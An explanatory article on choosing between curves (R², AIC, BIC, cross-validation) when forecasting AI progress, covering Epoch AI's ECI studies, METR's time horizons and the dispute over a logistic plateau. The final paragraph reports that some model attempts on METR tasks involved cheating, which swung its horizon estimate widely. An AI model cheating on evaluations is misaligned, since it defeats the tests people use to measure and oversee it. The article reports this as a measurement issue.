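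Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested how often the formula with the highest R² is the right one. They took 26 readings along an S-curve whose formula they knew, added random noise and fitted nine S-shaped formulas, repeating this 2,000 times at each of six noise levels. With noise of 0.2% of the curve's height, the average R², adjusted for the number of constants, was 0.99998 for the true formula and 0.9996 for an ordinary logistic. Choosing by R² found the true formula in 43% of cases, while choosing by AICc, a score based on likelihood, found it in 82%. With 4% noise, these rates fell to 35% and 49%, even though the readings covered the whole S-curve.

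### The price of extra parameters

Scores of this kind start from the likelihood L, the probability that a curve gives to the observed data, allowing for random errors of a certain size. A curve with more adjustable constants, or parameters, can usually reach a higher likelihood on the same data, so the two most common criteria add a penalty. With k parameters and n data points,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

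BIC = k · ln n − 2 ln L

and the curve with the lowest value wins. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates which curve would best predict a fresh set of data from the same process. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates how probable each curve is, assuming that one of them is true and that all were equally plausible beforehand.

Suppose a forecaster has 15 data points and compares a straight line with a curve that has two more parameters. AIC adds a penalty of 4 for the extra parameters, so the curve scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood, ln L, by more than 2. BIC adds a penalty of 2 ln 15, or about 5.4, so ln L must rise by more than 2.7. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, ln L rises by (n/2) · ln(RSS of the line / RSS of the curve), where RSS is the sum of squared errors, so each threshold corresponds to a minimum reduction in RSS. AIC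 penalizes extra parameters too little when data are scarce, and the standard correction, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to it, where k is the number of fitted parameters, including the variance of the random error.

| Criterion | Cost of two extra parameters | Required rise in ln L | Required cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 4.0 | 2.0 | 23% |
| BIC | 5.4 | 2.7 | 30% |
| AICc | 8.5 | 4.2 | 43% |

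The choice of criterion can affect how strongly the data favour a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compared one straight line with two lines that meet at a break, using the 17 models that had set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best break came in April 2024, when the slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15. R² was 0.965 with the break, and the published scores imply about 0.94 without it. Adding the break lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The difference in AIC corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the break, but with the small-sample correction the odds would be only about 2 to 1.

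A break can also count as more than one parameter if the researcher searches for its date, because random errors then have many chances to look like a break. According to *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025), the date adds the usual 2 to AIC if the two lines meet, as Epoch AI required them to, but 6 if the trend can jump. A jump at an unknown date, followed by a new slope, would therefore have to raise ln L by more than 5 to lower AIC. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) reports that in practice AIC often selects far too many breaks.

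### Filling a gap and predicting what comes next

AIC and BIC use the same data to fit and to judge a curve. Leave-one-out validation instead removes one reading, fits the curve to the others and checks how well the curve predicts the missing one. The researcher repeats this for every reading and combines the errors.

For a trend over time, most of these tests are interpolation, because the missing reading has neighbours on both sides. If we leave out the third of the six logistic readings, 15.4, an exponential fitted to the other five predicts 15.2, an error of 1.5%. If we leave out the last one, 111, the exponential predicts 117, an error of 5%. Four years after the last reading, the exponential is about 150% too high. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Radial Velocity Analysis Using Leave-one-out Cross-validation* (2026) describes a similar problem in astronomy. Neighbouring readings that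 share random errors help to predict the missing one, so the test is less sensitive to slow changes.

*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) measured this bias. In its simulations, leave-one-out validation overstated how well a curve would forecast the next reading for every type of series that was not constant, especially those with a trend. On a series of 98 yearly water levels of Lake Huron, leave-one-out gave a total score of −88.9, while forecasting each year only from earlier years gave −93.5 (higher is better). The gap is small, equivalent to about 6% in the probability given to a typical year's level, but these forecasts looked only one year ahead. Predicting one step ahead is closer to interpolation than predicting two, as *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) points out.

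Rolling-origin validation is a better test than the common practice of holding back only the end of a series. Forecasters fit a curve to the data up to a certain date, score it on later data, then move the date forward and repeat. As Christoph Bergmeir explains in *Forecasting* (2020), the held-back data gradually join the data used for fitting, so less of a short series is wasted.

| Method | Question |
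|---|---|
| R² | How much of the variation in these data does the curve account for? |
| AIC | Which curve would best predict a fresh set of similar data? |
| BIC | Which curve is most probably true, if one of them is? |
| Leave-one-out | How well does the curve predict a missing reading from all the others? |
| Rolling-origin | How well would the curve have predicted later readings at the time? |

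Rolling-origin validation can distinguish between two curves only if their forecasts differ over the period used to score them. For example, the rival curves for METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* give similar projections until about July 2026.

### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers used rolling-origin validation on four measures of AI progress. They took the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another they built from WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning benchmark. On each measure they compared eight curves, where y is the measure, t is the time in years and the other letters are fitted constants:

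| Candidate | Formula | Growth of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, whichever has the lower BIC | May change once |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c·ln t), with c ≥ 0 | Constant or speeding up slightly |
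| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | Constant or speeding up |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeding up |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), with c > 0 | Speeding up |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

METR's time horizon is on a logarithmic scale here, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and an exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

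The first training window ended in January 2024 for METR's time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. This gave each curve at least four or five data points. The researchers fitted all the curves, measured their errors on later data, then added the next data point and repeated the process. They calculated the typical error for the next data point and for all data within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the main test, because a shorter period would hardly count as forecasting and a longer one would leave too few tests.

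They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a line from one record to the next. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

Finally, the researchers checked whether the winner depended on a few data points. They dropped each data point in turn (or each block of 10% of the daily values) and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials. In a series of 20 models or fewer, dropping one influential model can be enough to add a curve to the set. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

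Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best candidate across these three measures was the reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a separate trend from other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

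WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, which makes a change in slope hard to detect, so this result is weak evidence that progress on WeirdML did not speed up.

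Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that show an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these areas, and computers can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

### No candidate with a ceiling

None of the eight curves levels off, so the study can't show whether a plateau is likely, although it can detect an acceleration. Six of the curves cannot slow down at all, and the other two, the reasoning split and the piecewise line, can only change from one constant slope to another.

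Adding such a curve would probably not have settled the matter. In a follow-up with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the ECI record had risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An S-curve can imitate that line. The next table compares it with

ECI = 120 + 60 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t is the number of years since early August 2025. This curve has a ceiling of 180.

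| Date | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 137.4 |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.1 | 150.1 |
| 9 June 2026 | 162.0 | 161.9 |
| 3 September 2026 | 165.3 | 164.8 |
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 168.2 |
| 1 January 2028 | 184.1 | 175.0 |
| 1 January 2030 | 212.5 | 179.3 |

From September 2024 to June 2026, the two curves never differ by more than 0.3 points. Both miss the 13 record scores in that period by about 0.9 points on average. The data don't favour a ceiling of 180 in particular, and S-curves with much higher ceilings would fit equally well. Both curves' forecasts for January 2027 fall within Epoch AI's 90% range of 166 to 176.

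The first new record after the follow-up was a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mid-September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The straight line had predicted between 165 and 166 for the first half of that month, and the S-curve about 165. The old trend for non-reasoning models would have reached only 145. The score is therefore strong evidence that the faster trend has continued, but it doesn't help distinguish the straight line from the S-curve.

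### The break and the reasoning models

The researchers also chose their candidates with hindsight. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already reported that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster in June 2024, when the first ECI window ends, could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models because there were none. The reasoning split's good score is evidence that the two trends stayed fairly steady once they had begun, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

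AIC and BIC do not penalise this kind of hindsight, because they count only the parameters that researchers declare. *Parameter estimation of the Solow–Swan fundamental differential equation*, for example, compares 29 growth formulas that differ only in one exponent, picks the best, and does not count the exponent as a parameter. Trying many formulas makes it more likely that one will fit well by chance, much as trying many break dates does.

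The estimated break comes before OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, which is puzzling at first sight. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar result for time horizons. Its author repeatedly removed a random fifth of the data and searched for the break each time. The middle estimate was late April 2024, and 95% of the estimates fell before mid-May. Several models without built-in reasoning already seemed to lie on the faster trend.

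Epoch AI's method may have produced the early date, because it forced the two lines to meet even though reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope. In the follow-up, the reasoning line starts nearly 5 points above the other line. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A fit that doesn't allow a jump would therefore tend to put the break too early, even if the change came in September.

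An earlier change in training may also have caused part of the acceleration. Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested that companies were using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers before they released models that reason at length. Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used while answering. Its labels can't separate these causes. In the follow-up, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model, so from then on the split depends only on the release date.

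### Few data points with related errors

Rolling-origin validation produces many error scores from very little independent evidence. Between the end of the first training window and the study's publication, at most four non-overlapping six-month test periods fit for METR's measure, three each for the ECI and mathematics, and two for WeirdML. All the other test periods overlap with these. Bürkner and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty of such scores only from forecasts that do not overlap, which would leave very few forecasts to use here.

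Errors are also correlated because models take the same tests. If METR has overestimated how long people need for a group of tasks, the time horizons of all models near that level will be too high. AIC and BIC, in their usual form, treat errors as independent. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, adding the break raised ln L by about 4.6 with 17 data points. If correlated errors made those points only as informative as nine independent ones, the gain would shrink to about 2.4, barely above AIC's threshold of 2.

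For the same reason, agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement, such as benchmark designers choosing tasks with existing models in mind. The post doesn't demonstrate that this happened, but three measures that cover similar skills and many of the same models still don't confirm a trend independently.

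Using only record-setting models adds two further problems. A record is partly luck. If two equally good models each have a random error of 2 points, the higher score is on average 1.1 points too high, and with ten such models the highest is 3.1 points too high. More competition can therefore look like faster progress. (Scores of early models are less certain, which inflates early records and works in the other direction.)

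The other problem is that a data set of record-setters would contain no points from a plateau, because no new records would be set if progress stopped. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the trend line rose by more than three points. The fit includes no data points from those 12 weeks. GPT-6 Astra then brought the record back to the line, but a longer pause would also have added no points to the fit. The April study partly solves this problem in the version that carries the latest record forward to every day, because a pause then appears as a flat stretch.

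All of these scores also measure only how the candidate curves compare with each other. AIC will rank the curves even if they are all wrong, and BIC's probabilities can't be taken literally if none of the curves is true. Probably none is true for AI progress, which depends on investment, new methods and changing tests. A wrong curve can still forecast well for six months. Forecasters can check it by looking for patterns in its errors and counting how often outcomes fall within its predicted ranges.

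### Weighting several curves

Instead of picking one curve, forecasters can combine the forecasts of several and give more weight to those with better scores. The usual formula for Akaike weights is

wᵢ = e^(−Δᵢ/2) / Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ/2)

where Δᵢ is the gap between curve i's AIC and the lowest AIC on the list, and the sum runs over all the curves. For the 17 ECI records, this gives the two lines with a break a weight of 93% and the single line 7%. With AICc, the weights are about 69% and 31%.

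These weights show how uncertain the choice of curve is. In simulations by Spiess and Neumeyer, at the highest noise level, the true formula received a weight of only 36% and an ordinary logistic received 21%. A forecaster who used only the formula with the highest weight would have ignored the other 64%.

An average can also hide an important disagreement between forecasts. For the ECI in January 2030, the straight line predicts 212 and the S-curve predicts 179. If each gets a weight of one half, their average is 196. Keeping both forecasts with their weights is more useful, because planners can then prepare for either outcome.

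Akaike weights also depend on fit to past data, which is a poor guide to forecasts several years ahead. Bürkner and colleagues mention an alternative, stacking, which can choose the weights that would have given the best combined forecasts of later data. Stacking suits forecasting better, but forecasters of AI progress would have to estimate the weights from the same few overlapping periods.

Under any weighting method, the weights depend on which curves are on the list of candidates. Suppose one bounded and one accelerating curve fit equally well and each gets half the weight. If the forecaster adds four more accelerating curves that fit equally well, the bounded curve's weight falls to one sixth with no new data. Epoch AI's list contains several accelerating curves and no bounded one, so Akaike weights calculated from it would give a plateau no weight. Forecasters can avoid this by first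 dividing the weight between types of curve, such as bounded and unbounded, and then between the formulas within each type. But when both types fit the data equally well, forecasters have to choose the first division themselves.

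## The dispute over the time-horizon trend

METR fitted an exponential curve, which is unbounded, to its time horizons. In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve, which is bounded, to the same data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They found that its inflection point had passed eight months earlier. METR has measured several stronger models since then, so we can now check both forecasts.

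### From task results to a trend

METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. It times skilled professionals on the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (4 hours for times of 2 and 8 hours). Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The tasks range from single steps that take one second to projects of up to 30 hours. For example, picking a shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, and speeding up a trading program takes eight hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

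AI systems then attempt each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is based on human performance. METR fits its logistic formula to these results, giving less weight to individual tasks from large families of similar tasks. It then fits the trend line to the logarithms of the horizons.

The last step reduces thousands of attempts to 12 points, and these points share errors. If the tasks of a certain length happen to be easy for AI, every system's horizon comes out too long. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. For example, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Horizons measured in maintainers' time would be much shorter, but would double just as fast if the ratio were the same for short and long tasks.

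Errors in estimates of how long tasks take change the slope of the trend when they vary with task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues, using the benchmark's own time estimates. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. This is probably partly because the benchmark's estimates were far too low for easy issues. The typical estimate in the easiest group was 4 minutes, but METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on the four issues they tried. Weak models mostly solve easy issues, so their horizons came out too short, which made the trend too steep.

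### The curves METR considered

Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly. They discussed three other options but did not use them for forecasts. The first was a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. It includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it can always fit at least as well. The second was a family of random growth models that can go to infinity and usually give very wide ranges. The third was a logistic curve. They wrote that its early part looks like an exponential and that, without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

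Ge and colleagues write instead that METR fitted a logistic curve, found an inflection point far in the future and ruled out a near-term plateau on that basis. In the version of its paper that includes o3, METR discusses the logistic curve but gives no inflection date, saying only that the data can't determine one.

### Doubling times by start date

The exponential's growth rate depends on where the data start. In January 2026 METR published new estimates from its enlarged suite of 228 tasks, along with doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table shows when the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) if it grew at each rate from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025.

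| Data since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

(The first row combines new estimates with old ones for models from before 2023, which METR did not test again.)

Forecasters who use all the data assume that the recent speed-up is noise or will fade, while those who use only data from 2024 onward assume that it will last. Epoch AI compared curves and found strong evidence of an acceleration, which counts against the slowest rate, but the fastest rate is estimated from the fewest models.

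Changing the tasks also affected the trend. On the old suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes. The doubling time between the two models therefore fell from 188 days to 148, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

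### A logistic fit to the same horizons

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted

horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

where σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

On the old suite, METR estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July). The curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, or roughly 200 minutes, so on this curve no model would ever have a 50% horizon much longer than three hours.

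Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They call a plateau "highly plausible" and continued exponential growth plausible too. But in their abstract they go further and argue that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. A good logistic fit can't establish that, because the early part of a logistic curve is close to an exponential.

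They also propose a reason for a slowdown. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability and the boost it gets from reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ · b(date) · (1 + γ₂ · r(date))

Here b and r are both logistic curves, and r applies only to reasoning models. Fitting this formula to METR's task results put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, growth in base ability had already begun to slow, and growth in reasoning would soon do the same unless another breakthrough took over.

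The data can hardly separate the two curves. The last frontier model on the list that clearly lacked built-in reasoning is from October 2024, a month before the estimated inflection point of base ability. For later models METR observed only the product of the two curves, and a faster base curve with a slower reasoning curve would give nearly the same horizons. The inflection point for reasoning was also still in the future when it was estimated, from about seven models. Dates estimated this way tend to be too early, as with the epidemics and sales curves.

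### What the theorem on products shows

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of their model. It multiplies k logistic curves whose inflection points are a fixed distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Long before its inflection point, each factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like e^(kx). Once a factor has passed its inflection point, it contributes little further growth. Between x = 0 and the last inflection point, the product is roughly

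exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last one, it stays between a quarter of the ceiling and the ceiling. The next table shows three factors with inflection points at x = 4, 8 and 12.

| x | Share of ceiling | Doubling time, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000004% | 1.0 times |
| 4 | 0.0003% | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 0.9% | 2.0 times |
| 12 | 49% | 5.8 times |
| 16 | 98% | About 160 times |

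The theorem confirms that a series of bounded technologies can produce a long period of very fast growth and then a plateau. But the plateau follows from assuming that there are only k factors and that each is bounded. If engineers find another factor, growth continues, and the theorem does not give the value of k.

The doubling times in the table also lengthen from the first inflection point onwards, while METR's have shortened. In the simplified model, every technology contributes to growth from the start, even before it is invented. The fitted model avoids this by switching reasoning on only for reasoning models, which allows a burst of faster growth. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the fitted model's forecast.

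### Why 27.37 against 339.93 is a poor comparison

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, which is in squared minutes. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimised or matched | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | Results on individual tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
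| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, spline | Results on individual tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | Results on individual tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

(A spline is a flexible curve made of several joined pieces.)

The comparison favours the single logistic, which has the lowest error by a factor of 12. The error is measured on the same models used for the fit, and the logistic has one more constant than METR's exponential. It is also the only curve fitted by minimising the error in the table. The last row shows how much this matters. Its formula reduces to a plain exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so it could not do noticeably worse than METR's curve if it were fitted to the same target. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something else, and they acknowledge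 that this makes the comparison unfair.

Measuring error in squared minutes also gives early models almost no influence on the fit. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 gives GPT-4 a horizon of 22 seconds and GPT-2 one of 0.2 milliseconds. METR's estimates are 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 seconds for GPT-2, but these misses add very little to the squared error in minutes.

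A logarithmic scale suits the data better because METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. On the old suite, the 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both intervals extend about a factor of two in each direction from the estimate. A fair test would score both curves on the same scale, using models released after the fits.

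### What later models showed

The first such model came out within a week of the last one on Ge and colleagues' list. METR had published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite before Ge and colleagues' preprint appeared, but the preprint did not include it. That estimate is well above a ceiling of 200 minutes, although its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes is too wide to rule the ceiling out.

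Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, and that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The logistic curve's ceiling would rise to about five and a half hours on the new suite, because METR's estimates for mid-2025 models had also risen. That ceiling falls just inside the interval, so even this measurement doesn't quite exclude it.

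It doesn't rule out any of METR's three growth rates either. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, the three doubling times imply horizons of about 7, 9 and 15 hours six months later, and the interval contains all of them. But the central estimate suggests that the seven-month doubling time was too long.

METR's results have made a logistic plateau at three to six hours implausible on this measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May, at the edge of what METR could measure. By November, METR's time horizons for newer models were longer still.

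Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists Ge and colleagues' paper first among failed predictions of a slowdown, ahead of decades of forecasts that solar power was about to level off. That is harsh, since Ge and colleagues disclaimed any rigorous forecast, but the curve they published did fail within months.

Ge and colleagues turned the preprint into a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The new title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, drops the original's question mark. The abstract repeats that the inflection point has already passed in METR's "current data", and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. It does not mention the models released since, or the objection that the error comparison favours the logistic curve.

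### Four shapes in Moss's reanalysis

Jonas Moss reached a more cautious conclusion in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a LessWrong post. METR estimates time horizons and then fits a trend to them. Moss did both at once, using a statistical model from educational testing that gives every AI system an ability and every task a difficulty. In this model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

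Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability. Because ability works like the logarithm of the horizon here, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. The saturating curve likewise puts a ceiling on ability, whereas Ge and colleagues put theirs on minutes. The table gives Moss's mean dates for a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. (The longer threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI could automate programming.)

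| Ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

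The four shapes had nearly the same Brier scores and differed by at most about 6 points on a leave-one-out score. A leave-one-out score mainly tests how well a model fills gaps in the existing results, so even a larger difference would be weak evidence about 2030. Despite their similar scores, the straight line and the quadratic reach the longer threshold more than two and a half years apart, and the saturating curve practically never reaches either threshold. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

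Moss's intervals are too narrow, as Moss warns in the post, because they treat human times as exact. They also assume that the chosen shape is correct. The straight line's interval of June 2031 to October 2033 does not account for the chance that ability follows one of the other three shapes.

Moss credits Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's paper, with the objection that the main analysis used only METR's newer data set, although METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019. A METR author commented that most of the alternatives would fit this earlier period badly. The straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole range best.

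Moss responded by adding the older models and refitting all four shapes. The shapes' scores then differed by only about 3 points. However, adding the older models created a visible kink in the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well. Moss prefers the newer data for forecasting because they begin around the time of the kink.

Both have a point, because longer data normally help to tell curves apart, but here the extra years may belong to an earlier trend. The four shapes' similar scores on the full data don't show that they describe 2019 to 2026 equally well, since all four may miss the same kink. Fitting a line with a break would have been the natural test, but Moss did not do it because the calculations take so long.

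### Tasks of the same length

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what "80% success" means when some tasks of a given length are much harder than others. A system may succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, but less often on a random task of that length, because the hard tasks lower its average success rate. For one model from late 2025, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's was about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for random tasks.

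Moss had assumed that METR used the first definition. METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the second, since their logistic fit includes both easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew that claim. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. One likely reason is that Moss did not separate tasks that people had been timed on from tasks whose length researchers had only estimated, so errors in those estimates looked like real differences in difficulty.

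The choice of definition changes forecasts less than the choice of curve. With a straight line, switching from the first definition to the second moves the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. With a saturating curve, AI almost never reaches that level in the forecasts.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In METR's formula, every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from results for 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. Their horizon estimates improved on METR's most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

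Steady progress can look like a jump over a range of task lengths where difficulty rises slowly. Suppose ability rises by 1 point a year. Suppose also that each doubling of task length normally adds 1 point of difficulty, but adds only a quarter of a point between 2 and 32 minutes, and 4 points beyond 128 minutes.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
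| Time horizon (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 152 | 181 |

The horizon grows sixteenfold in the second year and then seems to level off after the fourth, although ability rises by the same amount every year.

The flat stretch probably did not cause the acceleration on METR's chart. Because METR's formula forces a straight line through it, the published horizons behave almost like ability scores. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each system's ability directly and found that, after rescaling, it accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth METR observed. But the relationship could also become flat or steep beyond one day, where very few tasks were available to check it, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show this.

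Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that saying AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. On this view, Moss's ability scores don't provide one either, since they depend on the choice of tasks and on the formula. The objection doesn't affect a forecast such as "AI systems will complete half of METR's 40-hour tasks by 2027", which anyone can check without deciding how much improvement that would represent.

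### Where the tasks run out

METR can measure a system's time horizon well only if its suite includes many tasks that are too hard for that system. In January 2026 the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and METR had estimated the length of the other 26.

In a research note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much the analysis matters near this limit. He recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in several ways:

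| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because better results on easy tasks shorten the horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fit made the success curve shallower to account for them. A shallower curve falls to 50% at longer task lengths, and the suite has too few long tasks to correct the curve.

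The correction for task lengths addresses a selection problem. METR's estimated lengths are imprecise, with about 80% within a factor of four of the true value, so the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose length METR overestimated. This mattered little until systems became able to solve such tasks. Barry considers his correction very uncertain and says it could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

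The fall on private tasks comes mostly from a few machine-learning problems that METR had published. Opus 4.6 passed nearly every attempt at four of them, while Opus 4.5 had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the gap only shows how much a few tasks can change the result. At a doubling time of four months, the difference between 7 and 12 hours would look like about three months of progress. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

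Repeated attempts at a task add less information than their number suggests, so they can't replace more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of sets of eight attempts by a system at the same task would be all successes or all failures if the attempts were independent, given the success rate METR's approach predicts, but the actual share was 83%.

How METR scores cheating can matter even more. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. That range spans more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. If METR counted cheating as success for one model and as failure for the next, or the reverse, the chart could show a collapse or a jump without any change in ability.

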